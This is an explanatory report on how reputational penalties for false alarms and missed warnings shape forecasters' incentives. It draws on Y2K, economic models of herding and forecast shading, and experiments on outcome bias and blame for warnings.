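# Asymmetric reputational penalties for overpredicting and underpredicting catastrophe

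## What are false alarms and misses?

People who forecast disasters in public can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning of a disaster that does not happen, and a miss is a failure to warn adequately of one that does. Both can hurt the forecaster as well as the public, and there is no reason to expect them to hurt equally. If a needless evacuation would end a volcanologist's career while a late one would bring only an inquiry, she has a reason to delay a warning. She would have a reason to warn sooner if the penalties were reversed. The same is true of economists, epidemiologists, intelligence analysts and, more recently, people who write about the dangers of AI. Which error hurts the forecaster more is an open question, and the answer may well differ from field to field.

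The simplest case is a forecaster who only ever answers yes or no. Four things can then happen:

| | Disaster happens | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit (costs C) | False alarm (costs C) |
| **No warning** | Miss (costs L) | Correct silence (costs nothing) |

The costs, which follow Stephenson (2025), *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, fall on the public rather than the forecaster. People who hear a warning pay C for protection whether or not the disaster comes, while those who hear nothing lose L if it does.

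### When is a precaution worth its cost?

A rule for action follows from the table. Protection costs C whatever happens. Going without it costs L with probability p, which on average comes to p × L. Protection is the cheaper course when

p × L > C, or p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the social warning threshold, the probability above which a precaution is worth its cost to society. If a precaution costs $10 billion and prevents a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage, the threshold is 1%. At a risk of 5%, the expected damage is $50 billion, five times the cost of the precaution, so a government would be wrong to refuse to pay for it just because the disaster probably won't happen.

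The rule fits real cases only approximately. A precaution that works only half the time doubles the threshold, to 2% in this example. If a false alarm also makes people slower to respond to the next warning (the cry-wolf effect), C is larger than the cost of the precaution. The rule is also based only on averages, which may not be what someone facing ruin cares about.

Stephenson illustrates that last point with a hazard that strikes one day in thirty, where protection costs a tenth of the damage and the forecasts have moderate skill. To minimize average losses, the forecaster should raise the alarm on about 8% of the harmless days. To limit losses in the worst months, she should raise it on 23% of them. His figures imply that about five warnings in six are false alarms under the first policy and nine in ten under the second, even though she is making the best use of the available skill.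 But skill usually fades for the most extreme events, and Stephenson shows that as events become vanishingly rare, warnings save money on average only if they come much less often than the events, because there are so many harmless days on which a warning would be false.

### Warnings that come to nothing

A forecast of 5% doesn't fit in the table because it is neither a yes nor a no. Picking a threshold would turn it into one or the other, but each user has their own threshold. Someone whose threshold is 1% should treat 5% as a warning, while someone whose threshold is 10% should take no action. If the disaster doesn't happen, the same forecast was a false alarm for the first person and a correct negative for the second.

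People often skip this step and treat any mention of disaster as a prediction that it will happen. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, tells of villagers who run out at the boy's first warning, find no wolf, decide that his probabilities are wrong, and stay in bed on the day the wolf comes. One reader objected that if the boy shouts only "wolf" whenever he thinks the chance is above 5%, the villagers will reasonably ignore him, as people ignore oversensitive car alarms. That seems right, and it is a reason to state the probability. But stating it gives forecasters little protection. After the Y2K computer scare, a columnist in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, faulted experts for predicting disaster even though, by his own account, they had spoken of "only a 10% chance" of one.

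Good warnings of unlikely disasters are usually not followed by a disaster. Suppose a forecaster issues ten warnings of 5% about ten unrelated dangers, and all ten probabilities are exactly right. The chance that none of the disasters happens is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. It takes fourteen such warnings before at least one disaster becomes more likely than not, and with warnings of 1% it takes sixty-nine. At the prices above, ten precautions cost the public $100 billion and guard against expected losses of $500 billion, so they are well worth buying even though most likely none of the ten disasters will occur.

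The forecaster can still be criticized, because a run of empty warnings is evidence, though weak at first, that her probabilities are too high. If the true risk were 0.5% each time rather than the 5% she stated, ten warnings would come to nothing about 95% of the time, compared with about 60% if she were right. Ninety empty warnings in a row are much stronger evidence, since a true risk of 5% would produce such a run only about one time in a hundred.

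A forecaster who gave a disaster a 5% chance can hardly be faulted just because it didn't happen. A better criticism is that the evidence at the time supported a lower number, which can be true even if the disaster happens. The size of the error also matters. Suppose a precaution is worth taking when the chance of disaster is above 1%. A forecaster who says 20% when the evidence supports 5% has exaggerated, but the precaution was still justified. One who says 5% when the evidence supports 0.5% has persuaded the public to waste money on it.

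Calibration is the usual test for this kind of error. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The test needs many forecasts, so it is easy to apply to rain but nearly useless for a catastrophe that can happen only once. A forecaster can also pass it by quoting the long-run average every day, which tells people nothing new. This is one reason forecasting tournaments use scoring rules that reward more than calibration.

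Without a long record, people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Psychologists call this outcome bias and have reproduced it in experiments. If two officials see the same 5% risk of an eruption and only one evacuates the town, the other will look more sensible when the volcano stays quiet, even though that official's choice put residents at risk.

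### What an error costs the forecaster

The C and L in the table are costs to society. The forecaster can lose standing among colleagues, an audience, a job or promotion, or research funding, and is sometimes sued or, very rarely, imprisoned. This report counts all of these as reputational penalties, and they need not be proportional to C or L. A forecaster may face no penalty for missing a catastrophe that kills thousands if everyone else missed it too, yet a false alarm that cost the public very little may end her career.

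So the forecaster also has a private warning threshold, the probability above which warning is in their own interest. It would match the social threshold only by coincidence.

### Y2K and the preparedness paradox

In the table, a precaution limits the damage from an event but does not prevent it. When a farmer covers his vines, the frost still comes, so anyone can see afterwards that the warning was right. But many precautions prevent the event itself, which makes a correct warning look exactly like a false alarm. This is called the preparedness paradox, and Y2K is the standard example.

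Early programmers saved memory by writing years with two digits, which meant that many systems would read 2000 as 1900. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with United Nations backing, reported that people feared failures in electricity, telecommunications and aviation, errors in military warning systems, bank runs and political instability. By December 1999, few members of the public expected anything so bad. In an Ipsos (1999) poll of 21 countries and territories that month, 8% of those with an opinion foresaw serious widespread disruption, and 51% foresaw little or no economic damage.

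Americans spent about $100 billion on Y2K, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* includes an estimate of about £20 billion for Britain. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) suggests $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide, but admits that the evidence for this figure is poor.

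Then very little happened. The Senate committee knew of hundreds of faults, but none caused serious disruption and technicians quickly corrected most of them. A few faults, however, did real harm. Thomas describes a laboratory system, used at nine British hospitals, that got women's dates of birth wrong from January 2000. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong test results, and some at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further tests.

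Y2K may have been a disaster averted or a false alarm. Thomas, who led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K work and so is hardly neutral, cites faults that engineers found beforehand. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would have failed to fire. When a Swedish utility set a nuclear plant's clocks forward to 1 January 2000 as a test, the computers shut down the reactor. These discoveries prove that the faults were real, but not that together they would have caused a catastrophe. Shutting down a reactor is expensive, but it is also the safe response.

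Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues instead that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had argued in the press before the date that the danger was overblown. He says organisations should have fixed faults as they appeared, except in a few critical systems. His main evidence is that places that did little got through the night about as well as the United States. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and much of eastern Europe ignored the problem almost entirely.

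That comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about which countries did little. The Cooperation Center's figures, which Thomas reproduces, put spending in 1999 at $97 per telephone line in Italy, $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela. (Telephone lines stand in for computers, which nobody had counted.) Italy spent about half the American rate that year, which is a substantial amount. But Americans had already been spending for years, and their full $100 billion comes to about $580 a line. Bulgaria, at $2 a line in 1999, is a better example for the sceptics than Italy.

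Defenders of the effort also say that repairs were cheaper for countries that started late. According to the Cooperation Center, repairing a line of code cost $1 to $2 in 1996 but only a few cents later, once automated tools had improved. The Senate committee thought that outsiders had underestimated how much repair work took place in the last two months of 1999, and noted that many countries had simply turned their clocks back or put extra staff on standby. Quiggin replies that if starting late was so cheap, Australia should have started late. His argument is persuasive for a small business but less so for an air traffic control system, and in any case somebody had to pay for the tools.

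Another explanation is that countries hid their problems. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the committee found 32 countries that had officially reported no incidents although reliable news services had reported some there, and its chairman, Robert Bennett, said that many people abroad "were simply embarrassed". A country could hide a payroll error but not a national blackout, so this explanation does little to weaken the sceptics' case.

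Unlike these arguments, another of Quiggin's does not start from the outcome. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would come during 1999, as systems began to handle dates in the following year. No one reported a failure in a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin reasons that the best estimate for 2000 was zero. That goes slightly too far. If failures were independent, the chance of a 1999 without critical failures would have been about 0.5% with ten still to come, but about one in three with two still to come. Still, the lack of reported failures was good evidence against collapse, and it was available before 2000 began.

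In late 1998 experts projected that 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts and industrial equipment, would fail. The Senate committee reported that by the last quarter of 1999, testing pointed to 0.001%. The earlier estimate was at least 2,000 times too high, and this error could also be detected before 2000 began.

Estimates of how much Y2K spending was wasted vary widely. A columnist in Communications of the ACM suspected that 99% of the money spent on fixes was well spent. IDC analysts quoted in Computerworld thought the world had overspent by about $70 billion, a little over a fifth of IDC's estimate of the total. Quiggin would say more than half was wasted. Most plausibly, Y2K was a real problem and it was right to fix critical systems in advance, but by the second half of 1999 estimates of the probability of general collapse were much too high.

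None of this mattered very much to the people giving advice. Quiggin describes the incentives inside organisations as lopsided. A manager who recommended waiting would gain little if he was right, and would be blamed, possibly in court, if anything broke. A manager who recommended fixing everything was safe, because a quiet New Year would look like his success. The preparedness paradox can therefore hide a bad forecaster's mistakes as well as deny a good forecaster credit.

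People who had called for calm about Y2K gained little from it. The Australian Treasury had said that the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, but few people heard this forecast, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. In *Y2K*, a blog post written twenty-five years after the event, Quiggin says he got "vindication, but no credit". Those who had warned of disaster faced no lawsuits over the money. Other people seem to have suffered the penalty instead, as Thomas complains that Y2K is now used as an argument for ignoring experts who warn about climate change.

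## When does a forecaster gain by exaggerating a danger or playing it down?

A forecaster's private warning threshold depends on four amounts. A false alarm costs her a penalty A and a miss costs her M. If she warns and the disaster happens, she earns credit H for the hit. If she stays calm and nothing happens, she earns credit R for being right. When the disaster has probability p, a warning is worth pH − (1 − p)A to her on average, and silence is worth (1 − p)R − pM. Warning pays when

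p(M + H) > (1 − p)(A + R), or p > (A + R)/(A + R + M + H).

If the forecaster warns and nothing happens, she loses A + R, the penalty plus the credit she would have had for staying calm. Likewise, she loses M + H if she stays silent and disaster strikes.

Suppose A + R is 1 and M + H is 4, so the forecaster's private threshold is 20%. The social threshold in the earlier example of a $10 billion precaution was only 1%, so at a risk of 5% she keeps quiet about a danger that the public should pay to avert. If M + H is 199 instead, her threshold falls to 0.5%. She then warns at a risk of 0.7%, and the public spends $10 billion to avoid an expected loss of $7 billion.

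In both examples, staying silent before a disaster hurts her reputation more than a needless warning does, yet she warns too rarely in one and too often in the other. So knowing which error is penalized more isn't enough to predict which way she will lean. With a social threshold of 1%, her interests match the public's only if M + H is 99 times A + R.

The preparedness paradox makes warning even less attractive. Suppose people always heed the forecaster's warning, the precaution always prevents the disaster, and nobody can tell that it did. She then never gains H, and she loses A even when she was right. Her threshold for warning becomes (A + R)/(R + M). With A = 1, R = 0, M = 2 and H = 2, it rises from 20% to 50%. If A is larger than M, she does best never to warn.

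### The forecaster's dilemma

These payoffs matter only if someone checks the forecast, and people often check only after a catastrophe. If quiet periods bring neither penalty nor credit, A + R is zero and the forecaster gains by warning of everything. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the problem with a simulation.

One simulation used 10,000 random values of a quantity with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A third of the quantity's variance is predictable and the rest is random. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts it exactly. The "extremist" knows it too, but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Across all cases, the perfect forecasts miss by 0.64 on average and the extremist's by 2.51. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the perfect forecasts miss by an average of 1.35 and the extremist's by only 1.16.

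The extremist wins there because very large outcomes are mostly due to luck. Outcomes in the top 5% average about 2.1, of which only about 0.7 was predictable. The perfect forecasts are therefore too low by about 1.4, while the extremist's are too high by about 1.1. Denrell and Fang had earlier found a similar pattern among real economic forecasters, some of whom predicted extreme outcomes correctly but had poor records overall.

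Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, describes the incentives of a professional doomsayer. Nobody notices a prediction of financial crisis while the economy does well, but if the crisis comes, the forecaster gets television interviews, contracts and book sales.

Judging forecasts only when nothing has happened is just as misleading, in the other direction. Tichy, who works on forecasts for retailers, notes that if you look only at the groceries that sold nothing on a given day, every forecast above zero was too high. In the same way, any honest probability of disaster looks too high when no disaster occurs.

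Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year and happens once in twenty years. Three forecasters each choose a probability and repeat it every year. Their score for each year is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows their totals, and lower is better.

| Yearly forecast | 19 quiet years | Disaster year | All 20 years |
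|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 19 | 0 | 19 |

The honest forecaster scores best only if someone evaluates all twenty years together. A reviewer who checks the forecasts each December will prefer the forecaster who always said zero, since that forecast is the most accurate in nineteen of the twenty years. If the reviewer looks only after the disaster, the forecaster who always said it was certain will seem best.

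Long-range warnings are especially vulnerable to being judged too early. If a forecaster correctly gives a disaster a 50% chance of happening within twenty years, with the same risk each year, there is still an 84% chance that nothing will have happened after five years. A critic who calls the warning a failure at that point has little evidence for it.

### What a forecast reveals about ability

Economists who try to explain where penalties and credits come from usually assume that evaluators want to know which forecasters have good information, and that forecasters want to seem well informed.

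*Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025) considers an expert who can give risky or safe advice. If she recommends something risky, its success or failure is evidence of her ability. Safe advice provides no such evidence, so her reputation doesn't change. Experts who give risky advice may neither gain nor lose reputation on average, but the least confident of them are the most likely to fail, so they can expect to lose reputation. They therefore switch to safe advice even when the risk is worth taking.

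Whether that leads to silence or alarm depends on which advice is safe. Saying nothing about a quiet volcano is usually safe, but for the Y2K managers Quiggin described, the safe advice was to fix everything.

A forecaster who stays silent can be exposed by a disaster. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) has a model that allows for this. It is about managers choosing investments, but the same set-up works for disasters. Suppose half of all forecasters are experts, whose evidence points the right way 90% of the time, and the other half have evidence that is pure noise. Nobody knows which forecasters are experts, including the forecasters themselves. Disasters happen 1% of the time. If forecasters warn whenever their evidence points to disaster, an evaluator can use the outcome to revise the initial 50% chance that a given forecaster is an expert.

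The result depends heavily on how often the non-experts raise the alarm:

| Chance that she is an expert after... | Non-experts warn 50% of the time | Non-experts warn 11% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| a hit | 64% | 89% |
| a false alarm | 17% | 48% |
| correct silence | 64% | 50% |
| a miss | 17% | 10% |
| **Private warning threshold** | **50%** | **2.6%** |

If non-experts warn half the time, a correct warning is no more impressive than a correct silence, so a forecaster does best by predicting the more likely outcome. Evidence of danger raises the risk of disaster from 1% to only 2.3%, because disasters are rare and she may not be an expert. She therefore stays silent, even though 2.3% is more than twice the 1% risk above which a warning is worthwhile for society.

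If non-experts warn 11% of the time, as often as experts do, a correct warning greatly improves a forecaster's reputation. A false alarm barely hurts it, since experts raise many false alarms too. In this case, evidence of danger raises the risk to 4.7%, which is enough for her to warn.

Reputation can support honest warnings of rare events, but only if evaluators understand how hard those events are to predict. An evaluator who only counts right and wrong answers will push forecasters towards saying that nothing will happen. Fox and Van Weelden prove in *Costly transparency* that an expert may become more likely to act on whatever is most probable if evaluators can see the consequences of her decision. This can leave the public worse off when one kind of error does much more harm than the other.

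### Copying other forecasters

Suppose a second forecaster has evidence of danger but has seen a colleague stay silent. If non-experts warn 11% of the time, she puts the risk at 2.6%, which equals her private threshold. Any further reason to agree with her colleague will keep her quiet.

Scharfstein and Stein assume that two experts would see the same evidence, so a disagreement suggests that at least one of the two forecasters isn't an expert. If both stay silent and disaster strikes, they may still be experts who were misled by the same evidence. Valsecchi (2018), in *Learning from Experts*, a survey of economic models of advice, calls this "sharing the blame". The second forecaster therefore ignores what she knows, which is sensible for her but bad for the public, since the risk is still well above 1%.

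Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, show that forecasters can herd in this way even when experts' errors are unrelated. Scharfstein and Stein had thought it happened only if experts tended to make the same mistakes. The exact tie occurs only when non-experts and experts warn equally often. If non-experts warn more often, a forecaster will join a colleague's silence, and if they warn less often, she will repeat a colleague's warning even when her own evidence is reassuring. If enough forecasters report in turn, one of them is certain to start copying.

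Herding explains why forecasters agree, but not why they are calm. It leads to calm forecasts about rare dangers mainly because the first people to speak usually have nothing alarming to report. Once someone prominent has issued a warning, herding can lead to alarming forecasts instead.

### Shading a forecast and standing out

A forecaster who gives a number can also make it higher or lower than she believes. Suppose everyone expects a river to crest at 2 metres. A forecaster's private evidence points to 6 metres and is as reliable as the common expectation, so her honest forecast is 4 metres.

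Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, explain why the forecaster would rather not give her honest forecast of 4. An evaluator who thinks she is honest will work backwards from 4 and conclude that her private evidence pointed to 6. But she expects the river to reach only 4, and evidence that pointed to 6 would then look poor. She would prefer the evaluator to think that her evidence pointed to 4, so she announces 3.

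This trick works only on a naive evaluator. An evaluator who expects it will stop taking her forecasts at face value, so she gains nothing by shading them. She still won't report honestly, because if the evaluator trusted her exact numbers, she would be tempted to shade them again. In the equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe, she can credibly say only whether the river will be higher or lower than people expect, not by how much. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) finds the same loss of information under more general assumptions. Sophisticated evaluators therefore get forecasts that are vague rather than consistently too calm. Valsecchi notes that forecasters can't credibly convey anything if the public is sure enough of what will happen.

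This has some experimental support. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani had people report private information to evaluators who later saw the truth. As the theory predicts, people reported more honestly when the outcome was more uncertain. This suggests that forecasters may be less honest about rare disasters, since almost everyone is confident that nothing will happen.

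The pull towards common opinion also depends on forecasters not knowing how good they are. People with better evidence have reason to depart further from the consensus, so a forecaster who knows her own ability can show it by being bold, and weaker forecasters can imitate her. In a model by Prendergast and Stole that Valsecchi describes, newcomers exaggerate for this reason, but later become too reluctant to change their minds because a large revision would suggest that their earlier forecasts were poor. Other economists expect beginners who are unsure of their ability to start out cautious and grow bolder.

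Competition gives a clearer reason to exaggerate. Suppose the river forecasters enter a contest in which the closest forecast wins and ties split the prize. Most forecasts will be near the common expectation of 2 metres, so a correct forecast there earns only a small share. If our forecaster goes slightly above 4 metres, the chance of being right barely falls, but fewer people would share the prize. When everyone reasons this way, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula gives a forecast of about 4.5 metres.

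Contests can even lead people with no special knowledge to issue warnings. Imagine a hundred forecasters who all believe there is a 5% chance of a crash. If all of them predict calm, each can expect slightly less than a hundredth of the prize. One who switches to predicting a crash has a 5% chance of winning all of it, which is worth about five times as much. Others will follow until five people predict a crash and ninety-five predict calm, at which point nobody gains by switching. If the crash comes, the five will seem to have foreseen it, although they knew no more than the others.

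*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) models forecasters who want both a reputation for being well informed and to beat their rivals. They move their forecasts towards the consensus if they care mostly about reputation, and exaggerate if they care mostly about beating their rivals. They are honest only if the two motives cancel out.

To see which motive was stronger, Marinovic and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts of American economic growth published in *Business Week* from 1972 to 2004. The forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, when the best weight would have been 0.13. Competition could explain this, but so could overconfidence. Forecasts in an anonymous survey were even more spread out, although nobody could gain recognition from them. This doesn't rule out competition, because forecasters often seem to send the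 anonymous survey the same numbers that they publish under their own names. Ordinary growth forecasts are also only indirect evidence about warnings of disaster.

### Impatience and undated events

Timing can encourage exaggeration even when nobody is competing and the scoring seems fair. For example, a forecast of whether a volcano will erupt within two years can be settled as "yes" at any moment, but as "no" only when the two years are up. A forecaster who prefers to be rewarded sooner will therefore care more about looking good if the volcano erupts.

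Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, work out how much she should exaggerate. They assume a proper scoring rule, under which she would do best on average by being honest if she were patient. Let p be the true probability of an eruption, q the probability that it happens in the first year, and r the extra value she places on a reward that comes a year earlier. Her best forecast is

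(p + qr)/(1 + qr).

Suppose a forecaster believes a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, including a 5% chance of happening early, in which case she would also be rewarded early. If she values an early reward 20% more than a later one, she should report a 10.9% chance of disaster. If she values it twice as much, she should report 14.3%. If forecasters had to predict when the disaster would happen, a forecaster with no patience at all would put all the probability on the earliest possible moment.

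The bias reverses when an event can be ruled out early but not confirmed early. Someone forecasting whether a ceasefire will last until December has an incentive to give too low a probability, because only a collapse can settle the question before then. If an event could be either confirmed or ruled out early, the direction of the bias is unclear.

Hoga and Lehmann tested the theory on Metaculus, a forecasting website that awards points as soon as a question is settled. They compared 775 questions with a fixed date, such as who would win an election, with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. When forecasters gave a 25% chance, fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time and events with a deadline happened 17.1% of the time.

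The gap remained in a comparison of forecasts by the same 202 people, adjusted for differences in topic. An event with a true frequency of 30% got an estimated average forecast of 32.9% if it had a fixed date and 36.4% if it didn't.

The overestimate seems real, but impatience may not fully explain it. To produce that last difference, forecasters would have to care roughly 17% more about their score when the event happens than when it doesn't. That much impatience would be surprising, since the median forecast was for only 118 days ahead and the scores were points on a website.

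A simpler possibility is that people expect too much to happen. Hoga and Lehmann argue against a mental bias of this kind because forecasts were too low on a small set of questions asking whether something would *not* happen. Those low forecasts are evidence against a general habit of giving high numbers, but people who overestimate the chance of change would give them too.

Hoga and Lehmann expect larger effects over longer periods, which their data mostly don't cover. They also think the problem extends to informal predictions, since a commentator whose warning soon comes true gains a reputation immediately. A website could remove the incentive by awarding all points on a fixed date, but this wouldn't work for predictions made in a newspaper.

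### Which way will the bias go?

A forecaster can face opposite pressures from different people. Hotel owners near a volcano will notice a needless evacuation, but may never learn about a 5% risk that a volcanologist kept to herself. A court that meets after an eruption will hear from the families of the dead, not from people who lost business in earlier false alarms. The volcanologist's private threshold for issuing a warning will be high if the hotel owners have more influence over her career, and low if she is more afraid of the court.

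A forecaster's incentives also depend on when people judge her. Regular reviews during quiet years favour those who played the danger down, while an inquiry after a disaster favours those who warned. Human extinction is an exception, because nobody would remain to penalise a miss. She can also influence the timing by choosing whether to give a deadline. A warning with a deadline can turn out wrong when the deadline passes. Events can confirm an open-ended warning but never fully refute it, so a forecaster who wants to warn without risking her reputation has good reason to leave out the date.

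Finally, a forecaster's incentives depend on whether many others are forecasting the same event. The only official responsible for a volcano can't share the blame for an eruption she failed to predict, so she may warn too often if an inquiry would be harsh. A commentator among hundreds loses little reputation by missing a financial crash, because nearly everyone else missed it too, but could build a career on being one of the few who predicted it. Most commentators may then stay with the consensus while a few exaggerate the danger, even if they all privately believe the same thing.

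## Are people blamed for warning of disasters that do not happen?

A forecaster's incentives depend on what people would think of her after a false alarm and after a miss. Psychologists have studied both reactions, but usually separately. The most direct work on warnings is *Crying wolf*, a 2024 working paper by Caviola, Coleman, Winter and Lewis that reports ten studies with 5,342 participants.

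### Fear of blame

In Study 1, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risks who believed there was a 5% chance of a dangerous new virus emerging within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. If the virus emerged and there was no vaccine, it would kill millions, but if it never emerged, the money spent on the vaccine would be wasted. Even if "millions" means only two million, the vaccine would save 100,000 lives on average, at a cost of $100,000 each, so the warning was easy to justify.

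Half the participants read that their names would be public if they warned, and half that they would stay anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 in the public group and 2.90 in the anonymous group. Fear of blame therefore made people somewhat less willing to warn, but even the public group leaned towards warning.

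People can prefer to give warnings anonymously even if they don't expect a harsh penalty for a false alarm. A disaster with a 5% risk usually does not happen, so a forecaster who signed a warning of one would lose reputation on average, even if she gained ten times as much from a correct warning as she lost from a false alarm.

Three more studies compared unlikely risks with likely ones. In Study 2a, 539 Americans imagined warning of a storm. Some read that it had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others that it had a 99% chance of killing one million. All of them rated how willing they would be to give up a quarter of their monthly income to give the warning anonymously. In Study 3, 498 elected local politicians in the United States imagined writing a newspaper article about either a 1% chance of their town losing $100 million in revenue or a 99% chance of it losing $1 million.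 In Study 4, 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences imagined warning the public and the government about dangers from AI. One danger was unlikely but severe, the other was likely but moderate, and both were equally important to prepare for.

| Participants | What they rated | Unlikely, severe risk | Likely, milder risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public | Willingness to pay for anonymity | 3.67 | 3.24 |
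| US public | Fear of blame | 4.39 | 3.65 |
| Local politicians | Anonymous or signed article (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 4.14 |
| AI researchers | Worry about criticism | 3.56 | 2.96 |

A higher number in the politicians' results must mean a stronger preference for signing. Caviola and colleagues report that politicians favoured anonymity more for the unlikely risk, and that risk has the lower average. Both averages are well towards the signing end of the scale, so the typical politician was fairly happy to sign either warning.

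These averages differ by less than a point, even though a warning about the 99% storm would almost certainly come true. If participants had feared only being proved wrong, they should have had hardly any fear of blame for that warning. Some may have thought that people dislike whoever brings bad news.

The studies also can't isolate the effect of low probability, because the unlikely storm was a hundred times deadlier than the likely one. This kept the expected number of deaths about equal, but people may be more nervous about signing a prediction of 100 million deaths than one of a million, whatever the odds. The AI researchers' answers are also ambiguous, because critics can attack a warning about AI as soon as it appears, long before anyone knows whether the disaster will happen. The researchers may have worried more about seeming foolish straight away than about a false alarm years later.

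Study 2b repeated the storm experiment with 381 people in China. For both storms, they were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, and they were especially concerned about blame. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people in a more collectivist country may care more about what others think. Fear of the authorities could also explain the difference.

In Study 5, people were much more likely to warn of an unlikely disaster if others had already done so, since they would not have to take the blame alone. In Study 6, a simulation, the people most convinced of a danger spoke first and made it safer for others to follow. This is the same herding as in the economic models, except that it spreads alarm rather than silence. Study 7 found that people are also more willing to warn when there is objective evidence that anyone can check, such as an asteroid visible in the sky, than when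 the public has to trust their judgement.

### Judging a warning by what happened next

People might be wrong about how much blame they would get, so Study 8 asked judges and lawyers to evaluate a decision to warn. They considered the decision less justifiable if the disaster did not happen than if it did. This outcome bias is discouraging because the legal profession decides who was negligent.

In the classic demonstration of outcome bias, a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey, 20 students rated medical decisions that had turned out well or badly. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), using one of the original cases. A 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Either he or his doctor decided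 to go ahead. Some participants then read that the operation had succeeded, and others that it had failed.

Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The same decision averaged 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Failure lowered ratings of doctors' decisions more (from 1.81 to 0.45) than ratings of patients' decisions (from 1.76 to 0.90). The bias appeared even among the 44 people who said that the outcome should not count.

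This is a large effect, but the average rating after a failure was still above zero, so people thought less of the decision without condemning it. Nobody rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so we can't tell from the experiment whether failure brought blame or success brought extra praise. The difference matters to forecasters, who can live with a false alarm that earns no praise much more easily than one that ends their career.

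Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2021), in *By chance or by choice?*, measured credit and blame separately. In their experiment, a leader secretly chose between two investments for a group of three. One had a 75% chance of success but cost the leader a lot, and the other had a 25% chance and cost little. Group members estimated how likely it was that their leader had made the generous choice, first without knowing the result and then for each possible result. Erkal and colleagues compared the change in these estimates with the change that the laws of probability require. People responded to failure about as strongly as they should have, but to success only about three-quarters as strongly, so leaders got roughly the right amount of blame but too little credit.

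The bias came from participants who chose the cheap investment when they played the leader, and Erkal and colleagues excluded a quarter of the sample because their reported beliefs moved the wrong way or never moved. In the heart operation experiment, by contrast, Aiyer and colleagues found that people held the decision-maker more responsible for a success (6.01 out of 7) than for a failure (5.51). So it isn't clear that people generally give less credit than blame.

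Even if people give forecasters too little credit for correct warnings, this may not discourage warnings very much. Suppose a forecaster loses 1 point of reputation for a false alarm and 2 for a missed disaster, gains 2 for a correct warning, and gains nothing for correctly staying silent. She then benefits from warning whenever she thinks the chance of disaster is above 20%. If people give her only three-quarters of the credit she deserves for a correct warning, this threshold rises to just 22%. If she also gets credit for correctly staying silent, and people discount that credit too, the threshold rises even less.

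### Overreactions and underreactions

Unlike the experiments on investments and heart operations, *If it works we didn't need it* (Kominsky, Reardon and Bonawitz, 2021) examined attempts to prevent a disaster. Participants judged two expensive precautions: rebuilding a dam, which forced half a town to move, and cutting off electricity in hot weeks to avoid wildfires. They rated each precaution before and after learning the outcome, on a scale where 0 meant "didn't do enough", 50 meant "appropriate response" and 100 meant "complete overreaction".

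Even before they knew the outcome, people leaned towards calling the precautions overreactions. In the first experiment, the dam project's average rating was 76 when the risk was low and 56 when it was high. These ratings aren't necessarily mistakes, since moving half a town to guard against a small risk may be an overreaction. But they suggest that outcome bias is not the only problem a forecaster faces, because many people will think she is exaggerating before the outcome is known.

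In the second experiment, the average after a success was 57, while if disaster struck anyway it was 42. The title of the paper suggests that success makes a precaution look unnecessary. In fact the average before anyone knew the outcome was about 65, so learning that the precaution had worked made it look slightly *more* reasonable. It just didn't remove the impression of overreaction. The two final averages are also about equally far from 50, which gives no sign that people judge doing too much more harshly than doing too little. (Nearly half the people who took part failed the comprehension checks, and Kominsky and colleagues excluded them, so these figures describe unusually careful readers.)

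Explaining how a precaution works can help with the preparedness paradox. In the first experiment, participants thought better of a successful precaution if they read exactly how it had prevented the harm. *When you do it right it looks like you’re overreacting* (2021), an essay by the same researchers for the Social Science Research Council, recommends that officials explain how a policy is meant to prevent harm when they announce it. Y2K engineers could give such an explanation for particular faults, but it is hard to give one for a catastrophe that has never happened.

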